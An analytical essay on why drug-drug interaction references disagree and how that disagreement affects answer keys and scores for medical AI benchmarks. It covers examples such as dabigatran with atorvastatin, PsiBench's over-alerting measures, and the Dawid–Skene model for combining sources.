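Editors can agree on every known fact about a pair of drugs and still disagree about whether a plausible mechanism is enough for a warning. *Potential drug-drug interactions of antiretrovirals and antimicrobials detected by three databases* compared three references, which disagreed about taking the HIV drug atazanavir with the antibiotic azithromycin. Nobody had studied the combination at the time, but both drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, and atazanavir might slow the removal of azithromycin from the body. The University of Liverpool's database listed a potential interaction, while Micromedex and Drugs.com rated it as minor or none. The comparison found 76 pairs with a similar split.

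Evidence grades are less helpful for spotting such cases than they should be, because their definitions differ too. In the BNF, "theoretical" means that the editors predict an interaction from sound pharmacology. Micromedex has a grade with the same name, but according to Kontsioti and colleagues it requires documentation strongly suggesting that the interaction exists. The BNF's "study" grade can rest on formal studies of a different drug with the same mechanism, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the pair itself.

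Applying one drug's results to its whole class is another way to lower the threshold, and it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Some tyrosine kinase inhibitors, a group of cancer drugs, need stomach acid to be absorbed properly, and proton pump inhibitors reduce that acid. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues, 2021) advises no special precautions for imatinib and a risk assessment for nilotinib. For dasatinib, it advises using the combination only if the benefit outweighs the risk, so no single rating for the class would fit all three drugs.

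A good example of late updating is the combination of paroxetine, an antidepressant, with the painkiller tramadol. Paroxetine blocks the enzyme that converts tramadol to its active form, so tramadol may be less effective. The combination also raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin. The 2019 *Thesaurus* gave the pair its lowest grade, while the BNF rated it severe and Micromedex major. In 2020 the *Thesaurus* raised it two grades, to "not recommended".

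The BNF and Micromedex ratings in that comparison dated from 2018, so the researchers were not comparing them with an older copy of the *Thesaurus*. The French editors were apparently slower to act, though Kontsioti and colleagues do not report why. A benchmark that still used the 2019 answer would mark a model wrong for giving the French agency's later advice.

### Patients and products that a rating leaves out

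The antifungal itraconazole interacts with proton pump inhibitors when taken as a capsule, but not as a solution. A rating for "itraconazole" that doesn't specify the form can therefore be right for one patient and wrong for another.

The patient's history matters as well. Hochheiser and colleagues list several factors that change the risk of taking warfarin with an NSAID, including previous ulcers, use of a stomach-protecting drug and whether the NSAID is a diclofenac gel. Dose can matter just as much. Phansalkar and colleagues cite an analysis of 73 risky statin combinations that found more than half of the alerts were inappropriate because the software ignored each combination's dose limits.

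Comparisons of references can hide this information. When an entry had different ratings for different doses or routes, Kontsioti and colleagues kept only the highest rating. An answer key built the same way would turn a warning about high doses into a warning about every dose.

### When the studies conflict

Dabigatran with simvastatin is a better example of scientific uncertainty than dabigatran with atorvastatin. Wong and colleagues point out that the earlier report of extra bleeding with simvastatin or lovastatin is hard to interpret because its comparison group included atorvastatin, which may also interact with dabigatran. Their cohort analysis found no difference in bleeding, and two other cohort studies found less bleeding among people who took an anticoagulant with atorvastatin or any statin than among people who took an anticoagulant alone.

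*High-Throughput Computing to Detect Harmful Drug-Drug Interactions in Older Adults*, a study protocol, gives criteria for recognising conflicting evidence. One is that pharmacology suggests a risk that studies of patients do not confirm. Another is that those studies are inconsistent or weak. In either case the protocol calls for a new population study. Mixed ratings in references are also a criterion, but a test-writer should drop it, since they can have any of the other six causes.

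The size of an effect can also be uncertain. Pharmavista rates the heart-rhythm drug dronedarone as high risk with anticoagulants, Lexicomp as moderate risk and MediQ as low risk. Coumau and colleagues cite this as an example of how references can rely on sources that disagree about how strongly a drug blocks the enzymes that break down other drugs.

### Where error begins

A label error is an entry in the answer key that the people who built the benchmark would withdraw if someone showed them the facts. A key can therefore copy Micromedex perfectly and still contain a label error. Expert disagreement is a difference between competent experts or references that remains after slips and differences of wording are removed.

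The Micromedex rating of "avoid" for dabigatran with atorvastatin is probably an error. It is incompatible with Lexicomp's "no action needed", so the two references differ in more than wording. Both grade their evidence "good", so the evidence grades don't explain the conflict. A clinical guide, *Practical use of dabigatran etexilate for stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, allows the combination without a change of dose, and the volunteer trial and large patient study described earlier found no sign of harm from adding atorvastatin.

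Some doubt remains. *Information needs for making clinical recommendations about potential drug-drug interactions* reports that experts consider who took part in a study, because healthy volunteers may not represent patients well. An editor could discount the trial for that reason, but would then also need a reason to discount the patient study.

A disagreement is harder to classify when one reference still cites a study that a journal has retracted. The pair should be rated again without that study. If nothing else supports the warning, the entry is a label error. If a plausible mechanism remains, the editors might reasonably keep the warning and lower the evidence grade. Only the old grade would then be an error, and any remaining conflict with other references would be about the evidence threshold.

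Legal caution is a harder case because new facts might not change the rating. A publisher could know that the risk is small and still keep the rating high. Kontsioti and colleagues and Somogyi-Végh and colleagues both mention legal concerns as a reason for listing too much, but neither group traces a particular rating to them. A rating kept high for legal reasons would not be an expert judgment about harm, so it should not count as expert disagreement. Whether it is a label error depends on the test question. Benchmark makers who learned the reason for the rating should withdraw it as the answer to how dangerous the combination is, but it is a correct answer to how the reference rates the pair.

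Pharmavista marks caution more explicitly, with a separate grade for "contraindicated (as a precaution)". According to Coumau and colleagues, its editors tend to choose a severe rating when the mechanism is unclear, as with protein kinase inhibitors and the newer anticoagulants. An answer key that dropped the words "as a precaution" would overstate what the editors know.

A weakness of the definition of label error is that makers who refuse to withdraw anything will never count as having made an error. Someone other than the makers should therefore apply the definition.

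### Separating difficult pairs from strict references

Investigating pairs one at a time is slow, and a statistical model could do part of the work. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a form of measurement. In their model, the chance that labeler *i* gives item *j* the correct label on occasion *t* depends on a score:

score = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

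Here μ is the item's true label, β is how difficult the item is for everyone, ρ is the labeler's general tendency, and σ is temporary noise, such as tiredness. For questions that may have more than one defensible answer, Chew and colleagues add a term, δ<sub>ij</sub>, for a stable difference in how one labeler interprets one item.

With drug interactions, the items would be drug pairs and the labelers would be references. As a rough calculation, if minor counts as 1, moderate as 2 and major as 3, the 107 pairs in the anticoagulant study average 2.58 in Micromedex, 2.18 in Drugs.com and 2.03 in Lexicomp. Micromedex is thus about half a grade stricter than the other two in general, but two grades stricter for dabigatran with atorvastatin. Its general strictness explains only about a quarter of that gap. The other one and a half grades are specific to the pair, and one rating per reference can't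 show whether they reflect a considered judgment or a mistake.

Chew and colleagues tested their approach on 500 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labeled each question and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Trouble with mostly the same items across judges would suggest one shared truth, while stable differences between people would suggest several interpretations.

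Differences between judges accounted for 49% of the variation that the model attributed to these sources, and differences between items accounted for 40%. Particular combinations of labeler and judge accounted for another 10%, and the labelers for 1%. Chew and colleagues conclude that several interpretations describe the task better than a single truth. That seems too strong, because much of the variation is in how strict each judge was, which need not reflect a different interpretation, and four people are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers themselves note that people may consistently agree because they had the same training or use the same shortcut.

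Published references lack most of what this method needs:

- **Repeated ratings.** A reference gives one current rating for each pair. A later edition isn't a true repeat, because the evidence may have changed.
- **Overlap.** Each reference should rate the same pairs, but most pairs appear in only one.
- **Information about the labelers.** Of the three Swiss references, only Lexicomp published its procedure for grading severity, and none disclosed potential conflicts of interest.
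- **Independence.** *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID* describes Drugs.com as drawing on several databases, including Micromedex. Agreement between Drugs.com and Micromedex may therefore be partly copied.

A new study could collect the missing data by giving editors from several references the same few hundred drug pairs, with identical evidence and patient descriptions. Each editor would rate every pair, repeat some ratings months later and judge the other editors' reasons without seeing their names. Researchers could use the repeated ratings to find slips, and the shared set of pairs to tell whether an editor is stricter overall or disagrees about a particular combination.

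### What research or a better question could remove

More research could settle disagreements that depend on missing facts. Measuring azithromycin levels in people who also take atazanavir would show whether atazanavir affects the removal of azithromycin from the body, as suspected. A larger study of dabigatran with simvastatin could show whether the earlier bleeding result was correct. But researchers will never study every combination, because the 690 ingredients that the BNF, the *Thesaurus* and Micromedex all cover can form more than 237,000 pairs.

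Asking a better question could remove many disagreements with much less work. Hochheiser and colleagues' list of what an interaction entry should record leaves out severity. It includes whether the outcome is serious (for example, death, disability or permanent damage) and what the clinician should do in a specific context. A question about apixaban and diclofenac written this way would give the dose and form of diclofenac, the patient's kidney function and history of ulcers, and the date of the evidence, then ask for an action instead of a grade. This would deal with most problems of wording, late updating and missing patient facts. Requiring recorded evidence for every "safe" answer would cover interactions that a reference doesn't mention.

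Some scientific uncertainty will remain, and so will differences over purpose and the evidence threshold, which depend partly on how much risk people are willing to accept. One expert on the panel that Phansalkar and colleagues convened argued that an interaction should count as more severe when an easy alternative exists, because there is less reason to accept the risk. Two editors could agree on every study of a drug pair and still disagree about whether an easy alternative should affect the severity rating.

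## What existing medication benchmarks count as correct

Most people who write medication benchmarks deal with disagreement between references by choosing one and grading against it. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* found that studies of AI in clinical decisions take their correct answers from databases such as Lexicomp or from expert opinion. Either can be reasonable, but matching Lexicomp is a different result from satisfying a panel of pharmacists, and papers tend to report both as "accuracy".

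### Four meanings of "correct"

An answer about a drug combination can be correct in at least four senses. It can accurately describe what the combination does in the body, match what experts agree on, match what a named source states, or recommend the best action for a particular patient.

All four meanings of "correct" usually agree for the most notorious drug combinations. The antifungal itraconazole raises the level of simvastatin in the body, and high levels can destroy muscle tissue. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025), written for hospitals that test their electronic ordering systems, lists the pair as contraindicated because the risk outweighs the benefit. A benchmark made up only of such pairs would rarely need a stated definition of "correct".

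Doctors often prescribe spironolactone, a diuretic, with valsartan, which lowers blood pressure, to treat heart failure. Both drugs make the body hold on to potassium, and too much can disturb the heart's rhythm. A doctor might ask a model about adding spironolactone for a patient who already takes valsartan and whose latest blood test shows high potassium. The ratings below come from Shareef and colleagues.

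| Meaning of "correct" | Answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| True of the drugs | Together they can raise potassium further | A new study of potassium levels |
| Agreed by experts | Major in two of three references, and all three advise monitoring | A different group of experts |
| In conformity with a named source, here Micromedex | Moderate, monitor | A new edition, or a different source |
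| Best action for this patient | Do not add spironolactone while potassium is high | A new blood test |

A model that answers "major interaction, monitor potassium" has the pharmacology right and agrees with most of the references. It would still be marked wrong on a severity question whose answer key comes from Micromedex, which in this case, unusually, gives the mildest rating of the three. The answer is also bad advice for this patient, because Leapfrog Group lists spironolactone for a patient with high potassium as an order that should trigger a warning. It would be good advice for a patient with normal potassium.

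Two references can also agree on how drugs interact but recommend different actions for many drug pairs. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared ClinicalKey AI, an Elsevier product that writes answers from Elsevier's medical library, with LexiDrug, the current name for Lexicomp. On 280 drug pairs, the two agreed more than 99% of the time about the type of mechanism. But ClinicalKey AI advised avoiding 174 of the combinations, compared with 110 for LexiDrug. It recommended modifying the treatment for 32 pairs, compared with 108 for LexiDrug.

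The mechanism question was easy because it had only two possible answers, that one drug changes the level of the other or that their effects combine. The advice still differed widely, most of all for proton pump inhibitors taken with cancer drugs that need stomach acid. These acid reducers can cut the cancer drugs' absorption by 40% to 60%. ClinicalKey AI often recommended stopping the acid reducer, which protects the cancer treatment but may leave the patient with untreated stomach symptoms. If LexiDrug were the answer key, at most 110 of the 174 "avoid" answers could count as correct, regardless of what was best for the patients.

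### Benchmarks that follow one reference

*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took the labels for its 750 scenarios from LexiDrug. Three clinical pharmacists then reviewed every scenario independently and settled their disagreements by consensus. The model judges a single drug pair in 250 scenarios, picks which of two drugs interacts with a third in another 250, and looks for the one interacting pair among four to six drugs in the remaining 250.

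The pharmacists' review makes this key better than a plain copy of LexiDrug, since they could catch outdated or clinically irrelevant entries. But scoring against it still mainly measures agreement with LexiDrug. A pharmacist who finds "monitor" reasonable for a drug pair might also have accepted "adjust the dose" if the label had come from Micromedex. Blotske and colleagues note that other references may rate the interactions differently.

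That matters most in the single-pair task, where the model sees a drug pair with a LexiDrug category and judges whether the category is right. For half of the items, a program has replaced LexiDrug's category with a different one chosen at random, which the paper describes as a misleading or unsafe assessment. Another reference may support some of these replacements. For carvedilol, a blood pressure drug, with empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, Lexicomp advises monitoring and Micromedex advises adjusting the dose. If the benchmark presented this pair under "consider therapy modification", a model that agreed would lose a point even though that category fits Micromedex's advice.

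The best F1 on the single-pair task was about 60%, while the same models chose correctly 82% to 87% of the time on the three-drug task. A coin flip would get 50% on either. The models may have known which drugs interact but not how seriously, or they may have had a reasonable idea of severity that didn't match LexiDrug's letter ratings. The prompts defined the letters, which should have reduced confusion over wording, but only a second answer key could separate the two explanations. The models, GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B, are far behind current ones.

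Blotske and colleagues remark that ordinary software such as Lexi-Drugs performs perfectly on the interactions in its own database. This is true by definition when the database supplies the answer key. Micromedex would score below 100% on the same benchmark, but that would not mean it cannot identify drug interactions.

The paper's criticism of an older dataset, the DDI-Corpus, shows how an answer key can become wrong when people reuse it for a new purpose. The corpus was built to test whether software can extract what a text states, so it labels how drugs relate to each other in passages from a drug database and from medical abstracts. It gives "no relation" for warfarin and Coumadin, which are the same drug, and either "no relation" or "advise" for NSAIDs with aspirin, depending on the article. A sentence can mention both warfarin and Coumadin without describing an interaction, so "no relation"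 can be the right label for that sentence. But researchers treated the labels as facts about drugs, and as clinical answers they are absurd.

### Two results for GPT-5

Two hospital-oriented studies tested versions of GPT-5 within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. Both used ratings from Wolters Kluwer products as the standard, yet one reported a sensitivity of 95% and the other an accuracy of 65.5%.

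The 95% comes from *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, in which Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could spot interactions involving anesthetics. They gave it 40 invented surgical cases twice and graded the answers against Lexicomp, which they call the gold standard. ChatGPT got 76 of 80 right. All 40 cases contained a known interaction, so false alarms could not lower the score.

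One of the four failures concerned the interaction between the antidepressant escitalopram and the acid reducer omeprazole. ChatGPT recognized the interaction but left out Lexicomp's advice to adjust the dose or switch to another acid reducer. Grading by conformity to Lexicomp was probably fair here, because the missing advice is useful. Leapfrog Group gives a maximum dose for the closely related drug citalopram when a patient also takes omeprazole.

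*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) used real medication lists from 101 intensive care patients in Turkey. The researchers asked ChatGPT to report only major or contraindicated interactions and compared its answers with UpToDate's interaction checker, which they describe as a comparator and not a definitive gold standard. ChatGPT raised 726 alerts. UpToDate put 80 of these in its two most serious categories, D and X, rated 297 lower, and listed no interaction for the other 349.

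If UpToDate is only a comparator, some of those 349 alerts could be for real interactions that UpToDate leaves out. Others may have arisen because the researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two or three blood pressure drugs, as interactions, but did not mention this exception in their prompt. Even so, ChatGPT was probably warning too much, since another 297 of its alerts were for pairs that UpToDate lists but does not consider serious.

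The 65.5% accuracy figure hardly measures detection. It is the share of the 84 patients with a D or X interaction in UpToDate for whom ChatGPT gave the same letter. Answering "D" for every patient would have scored 64%. The paper also seems to have swapped sensitivity and precision. By its own counts, ChatGPT matched 44 of UpToDate's 54 D patients, which is a sensitivity of 81%, but the paper reports 70%. It also reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which is hard to reconcile with 84 of 101 patients having a serious one. The breakdown of the 726 alerts is more informative than the headline score, and the gap between 95% and 65.5% is very weak evidence about GPT-5.

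### Safe because nothing is listed

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the answer key for *RxSafeBench* from medical websites instead of one established reference. Their database contains 28,781 drug interactions, 6,725 contraindications and 14,906 pairings of a drug with a condition it treats. A language model turned these entries into conversations between a doctor and a patient. The benchmark has 2,443 cases, of which 1,380 involve interactions.

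After reading a conversation, the model being tested chooses from three drugs. One has nothing to do with the patient's condition. Another treats the condition but carries the risk built into the conversation. The third, which is keyed as correct, also treats the condition and counts as safe if the database does not list that risk for it. Under this key, correct means consistent with a compiled database, even where the database has gaps.

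Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the cases, including whether the keyed drug was free of harmful interactions, and kept the two best cases for each condition. GPT-4 could reject an obviously bad entry this way, but it is an odd choice of checker because it picked the keyed answer only 30% of the time on the interaction test. The eight models averaged 28%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 38%.

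Random guessing among three options would get 33%, so most of the models did worse than chance. They must have favored a wrong option, most likely the risky drug, which does treat the condition. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to take interactions into account, which is plausible, especially for models of that generation. But a model could also have taken the interaction into account and judged it manageable, or rejected the "safe" drug because of a problem missing from the database. Checking a sample of the missed cases in an established reference would show how often this happened.

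### PsiBench and the cost of a warning

Expert judgment is the main alternative to copying a source. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* applies 30 criteria to 2,069 cases. Seven clinical experts agreed on the criteria, which include whether a model warns about fatal drug interactions. NOHARM, another medical safety benchmark, also relies on doctors' judgments. But experts who agree on a criterion could still disagree about how to apply it, for example about which drug interactions can be fatal.

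PsiBench uses expert judgment about whether to alert the prescriber. According to *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, which introduced it in 2026, the experts who wrote its scenarios also worked on a yearly test that more than 2,000 US hospitals use. This appears to be the test run by the Leapfrog Group, an American organization that rates hospitals. Hospital staff enter fictional orders for fictional patients and record which warnings appear. To meet the standard, the system has to warn about at least 60% of frequent serious errors.

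PsiBench has 492 scenarios in 11 safety categories, so it covers much more than drug interactions. The scenarios fall into two groups.

| Group | Alert needed | No alert needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (98 scenarios) | 50 fatal errors | 48 "deception" scenarios |
| Operational (394 scenarios) | 261 serious errors | 133 safe orders, including 41 "excessive alerts" |
| Total | 311 | 181 |

Another measure, attribution, checks whether the model warned about the right kind of problem in the 311 scenarios that need an alert. This keeps a model from getting full credit for warning about the wrong problem, such as the patient's age when the danger is the dose.

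In April 2026 the researchers ran 40 models from 10 companies through every scenario three times, producing 59,040 answers. F1 ranged from 78.5% to 92.3%, and accuracy from 65.4% to 89.8%. Every model had a sensitivity of at least 81.4%, but specificity ranged from 6.1% to 81.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 had the highest F1, although both were a year old.

Three models caught every danger but raised false alarms on more than three-quarters of the safe orders (specificity below 25%). F1 barely reflects this, because a program that raised an alert for every scenario would still have an F1 of 77.5%, from 100% sensitivity and 63% precision (311/492). The lowest F1 among the 40 models was only one point higher. The published minimums for F1, accuracy and specificity are all consistent with a single model that caught all 311 dangers but correctly raised no alert on only 11 of the 181 safe orders.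 A model with perfect sensitivity and 25% specificity would still have an F1 of 82%.

The 41 "excessive alerts" make up almost a quarter of the safe orders. In Leapfrog Group's test, this category contains low-priority combinations that should not trigger a warning, such as the blood pressure drugs captopril and hydrochlorothiazide, or an NSAID with a thiazide diuretic. NSAIDs can weaken the effect of a thiazide on blood pressure, but interrupting the prescriber for each such order adds to alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings. Flagging the combination is therefore the wrong action for an ordering system, even though the interaction is real.

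Bates (2019), reporting on work to improve the hospital test, suggested that some hospitals may achieve high scores but over-alert. Counting needless warnings as errors makes over-alerting less rewarding. In PsiBench, removing the 41 items that do this would raise the F1 of a program that always warns from 77.5% to 81.6%.

Leapfrog's guidance also distinguishes between an alert and a hard stop, which prevents the doctor from placing the order. Warfarin with the antibiotic Bactrim should trigger an alert because the patient may bleed, but doctors can manage the risk by monitoring clotting and lowering the dose. Sumatriptan with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant, warrants a hard stop. A yes-or-no question about whether to alert has the same answer for both pairs, so a model could pass both items without distinguishing the combination that is sometimes acceptable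 from the one that never is.

PsiBench's answer key suits a model inside ordering software. It suits a chatbot less well, because a patient who asks whether ibuprofen affects a diuretic deserves a truthful answer even if the interaction doesn't warrant interrupting a doctor.

### What a single-source key costs

The anticoagulant study shows how much a benchmark score can depend on the choice of reference. Of the 107 drug pairs that all three references list, Micromedex rates 65 as major and Lexicomp rates 17. If a benchmark used Micromedex as its key for identifying major pairs, a model that perfectly reproduced Lexicomp's ratings would flag 17 pairs, so its sensitivity would be at most 17/65, or 26%.

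Shareef and colleagues list examples that narrow this down. Lexicomp rates spironolactone with valsartan major, but Micromedex rates it moderate, so at most 16 pairs are major in both. The number is at least 11, because all three references rate 10 pairs major, and Lexicomp and Micromedex also give that rating to apixaban with the heart drug diltiazem, which Drugs.com rates moderate. The copy of Lexicomp would therefore find between 17% and 25% of the key's major interactions. The same reasoning gives the range for a copy of Drugs.com.

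| Answers, graded against Micromedex | Sensitivity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of Lexicomp | 17–25% | 65–94% | 44–53% |
| Perfect copy of Drugs.com | 18–34% | 50–92% | 39–58% |
| "Major" for every pair | 100% | 61% | 61% |

Both respected references would score below a program that calls every pair major.

If Lexicomp is the answer key instead, a perfect copy of Micromedex would find between 11 and 16 of the 17 major pairs but raise 49 to 54 false alarms. These false alarms come from the same disagreement that makes a copy of Lexicomp appear to miss major pairs when Micromedex is the key.

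Asking how to manage a drug combination instead reduces the disagreement only a little. Micromedex advises avoiding or replacing 25 of the 107 combinations and Lexicomp advises it for 16, so a model that reproduced Lexicomp's advice exactly would match at most 64% of Micromedex's 25 recommendations. Only two combinations get this advice from all three references.

These figures leave out drug pairs that one of the references doesn't list. Across all the prescriptions in the study, Micromedex listed 414 interacting pairs and Lexicomp listed 582, with 235 in both. A system that copied Lexicomp perfectly would therefore find 57% of Micromedex's interacting pairs, and one that copied Micromedex perfectly would find 40% of Lexicomp's.

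An answer key limited to pairs that all three references rate the same would avoid the problem but test very little. Of those 39 pairs, 29 are moderate, 10 major and none minor. A model that always answered "moderate" would score 74%, and the key couldn't test whether a model exaggerates the severity of minor interactions.

### Grading the same answers twice

The calculations above use hypothetical models, but *Evaluating the Sensitivity, Specificity, and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing AI* (2023) graded four real chatbots' answers about 255 drug pairs against both Micromedex and Drugs.com. It counted a pair as a clinically relevant interaction if the reference rated it moderate or higher.

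| Chatbot | Accuracy against Micromedex | Accuracy against Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|
| Bing AI | 78.8% | 89.0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 46.9% | 52.5% |

Scoring the same responses against a different key gave Bing AI 26 more correct answers and ChatGPT-3.5 about 14 more. Bing AI was the most accurate and ChatGPT-3.5 the least under both keys, but a shift of this size could easily change the ranking of models with closer scores.

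Part of the increase occurs because Drugs.com lists 79 clinically relevant interactions among these pairs and Micromedex lists 47. Chatbots that warn often will therefore raise fewer false alarms when graded against Drugs.com. The two references must disagree on at least 32 pairs, so a perfect copy of Drugs.com could score at most 87.5% against Micromedex.

Bing AI also had the advantage of searching the web, and it often cited Drugs.com, so its 89% partly reflects its ability to find the answer key. The researchers also counted "could not classify" as "no interaction" in these figures. Bing AI could not classify 75 pairs, and Micromedex lists no interaction for 71 of them. About a third of Bing AI's correct answers under the Micromedex key were therefore pairs it had not classified.

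One reference can supply several answer keys, depending on the evidence threshold. *Improving Detection of Arrhythmia Drug-Drug Interactions in Pharmacovigilance Data* used statistical methods to rank drug pairs that might disturb the heart's rhythm. Its original answer key counted 372 of the pairs as non-interactions. The paper then checked the same pairs in Micromedex, using three evidence thresholds.

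| Interactions that count as real | Pairs counted as true, out of 372 |
|---|---|
| Established, probable and theoretical | 164 |
| Established and probable | 49 |
| Established only | 10 |

The methods performed well when theoretical interactions counted and poorly under the two stricter thresholds. A reader told only that the study "used Micromedex" would not know which result to expect.

The study also gives reason to doubt benchmarks such as RxSafeBench that treat an unlisted risk as absent. Micromedex described an interaction for 44% of the drug pairs that the original key had treated as negatives. The figure would be lower for randomly chosen drugs, because these pairs had already raised suspicion in reports of side effects, but the plausible wrong answers in a benchmark are not chosen at random either.

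### When one source is enough

The advantage of a single-source key is that anyone with the same edition can check every entry, and two research groups will grade the same answer the same way. Lee and colleagues defend their use of Lexicomp's categories as objective and reproducible, which is true in the sense that the graders' opinions don't affect the result. The key is harder to reproduce for readers without a subscription, or after the publisher changes a rating. Blotske and colleagues reduced this problem by publishing their dataset.

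The case for using one source is strongest when the question names that source. "How does Lexicomp rate apixaban with diclofenac?" has a single correct answer, and Micromedex's rating is irrelevant to it. A hospital that has built Lexicomp into its ordering system may want an AI model to give Lexicomp's rating, because an assistant that contradicts the alert on the same screen leaves the pharmacist to sort out the conflict. The hospital could look the rating up itself, so a model is useful where a lookup is difficult, for example when the medication list is scattered across handwritten-style notes full of brand names and abbreviations. A conformity test for that hospital should therefore use such notes as input rather than pairs of drug names.

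An answer key meant to represent a hospital's practice should come from that hospital's own settings, because hospitals that subscribe to the same reference can still adjust which warnings their staff see. Bates found large differences in test performance between hospitals that had the same software vendor and the same medication database.

A single-source key can't support a claim about how many dangerous interactions a model catches without evidence that the source identifies danger correctly. In the Dublin study of emergency admissions, the BNF's and Stockley's severe ratings taken together did not predict which admissions were due to a drug reaction. A single-source key also doesn't justify marking a model's answer wrong when another reference supports it. A benchmark can avoid much of this trouble by stating the reference, the edition and the definition of each grade in the question.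 The question then makes clear which of the two ratings for apixaban with diclofenac the model should give.

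## Combining references by voting rules and statistical models

If a test question asks how dangerous a drug combination is without naming a reference, its answer key needs to draw on more than one reference. The simplest way to combine them is a voting rule. A statistical model can also estimate how reliable each reference is, even when nobody knows the correct answers. Both methods work best when the references make errors independently, but drug interaction references probably don't.

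### Four voting rules

To combine the ratings from Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, benchmark makers could use the majority rating, use the highest rating, keep only the pairs on which all three references agree, or rank the references and use the rating from the highest-ranked one that lists the pair.

| Rule | Dabigatran with atorvastatin | Apixaban with diclofenac | Errors it lets through |
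|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Minor | No majority | Mistakes that two references share |
| Highest severity | Major | Major | Exaggeration by any one reference |
| Unanimity | Dropped | Dropped | Mistakes that all references share |
| Fixed order, Micromedex first | Major | Major | Any mistake in Micromedex |
| Fixed order, Lexicomp first | Minor | Minor | Any mistake in Lexicomp |

Majority vote rewards a model for the mainstream answer, which for dabigatran with atorvastatin is also the answer that best fits the evidence. It fails on apixaban with diclofenac only because the question allows three answers and each reference gives a different one. Two of the three references rate that pair at least moderate and two rate it below major, so a yes-or-no question about either threshold would have a majority answer. Taking the middle rating also works, because it gives "moderate" for this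 pair and, with three references, matches the majority wherever one exists.

Majority vote would settle all but about six of the 107 pairs that all three references list. But of the 1,143 pairs listed in at least one reference, 70% appear in only one. If a missing entry counts as a vote for "no interaction", the rule marks about 800 pairs as harmless, whether or not anyone has studied them. If a missing entry counts as an abstention, the one reference that lists each of those pairs decides its label, as in a single-source key.

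The highest-severity rule keeps every danger that any reference has recorded, so it rewards cautious models. It would also rate at least 66 of the 107 pairs as major and penalize a model for calling the interaction between dabigatran and atorvastatin minor. Adding a reference can raise ratings in the answer key but never lower them.

Requiring unanimity avoids that, but it would keep only 39 of the 107 pairs. Any errors in those 39 would also be hard to notice, because no reference contradicts them.

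Ranking the references in a fixed order gives an answer for every pair that any reference lists, and rewards a model for matching the top reference. Putting Drugs.com first would give "minor" and "moderate" for the two pairs, which is probably the best result of any order, but two pairs are too few to justify a ranking.

The choice between a lenient rule and a strict one can greatly change sensitivity and specificity. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection* looked for side effects in four databases of patient records, using 162 drug-outcome pairs for which the researchers already had an answer. Counting a side effect as real if any one database flagged it gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 41%. Requiring all four to flag it lowered sensitivity to 13% and raised specificity to 90%. These were side effects of single drugs, so the numbers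 won't carry over to interaction references, but the same trade-off applies whenever a rule requires agreement from every source instead of any one.

### How the Dawid–Skene model works

Voting rules give each source either the same weight or a weight that the benchmark makers choose. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the weights from the answers. They were working with medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response is unknown. Their model is the best-known latent-class model, which assumes that each item belongs to a true class that nobody observes.

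The model gives each source its own fixed error rates. For a yes-or-no question these are its sensitivity and specificity. The method then goes back and forth between the labels and the error rates:

1. Guess the true label of every drug pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each source's sensitivity and specificity and the share of pairs that interact.
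3. Use those numbers to recalculate the probability that each pair interacts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that after step 2 the estimated share of interacting pairs is 0.2. Source A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, so it flags pairs freely. Sources B and C flag them sparingly, each with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95. For one drug pair, A answers yes while B and C answer no. Step 3 compares how likely those three answers are in each case:

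Real interaction: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045

No interaction: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.289

Probability of a real interaction: 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.289) = 0.13

When step 2 repeats, it counts this pair as 0.13 of an interaction and 0.87 of a harmless pair. Most of A's "yes" therefore counts as a false alarm, which lowers A's estimated specificity.

The error rates here are invented, but the pattern resembles dabigatran with atorvastatin, where the reference that rates most severely disagrees with two others. With these error rates, if a probability above 50% counts as yes, the model gives the same result as a simple majority vote for all eight possible combinations of answers. Unlike the vote, it also gives a probability, which is 13% if only A's answer is yes and 75% if B's is too.

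That probability is useful when some mistakes are worse than others. If missing an interaction is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a warning makes sense whenever the probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, as it is for this pair. An answer key built this way records when to warn rather than what is most likely true, so its makers should say which they are grading.

The Dawid–Skene model can clearly outperform majority vote when raters' error rates depend on an item's true class. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three such raters labeled each of 1,500 items. Majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% because it estimates separate error rates for each class, which voting can't do. Interaction references plausibly have errors of this kind, since one that lists many pairs will raise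 more false alarms and miss fewer interactions than one that lists few.

For severity, each source gets an error-rate table that lists the probability of each rating for each true grade. The model could then learn that Micromedex often rates pairs as "major" when their true grade is moderate, and give its "major" ratings less weight.

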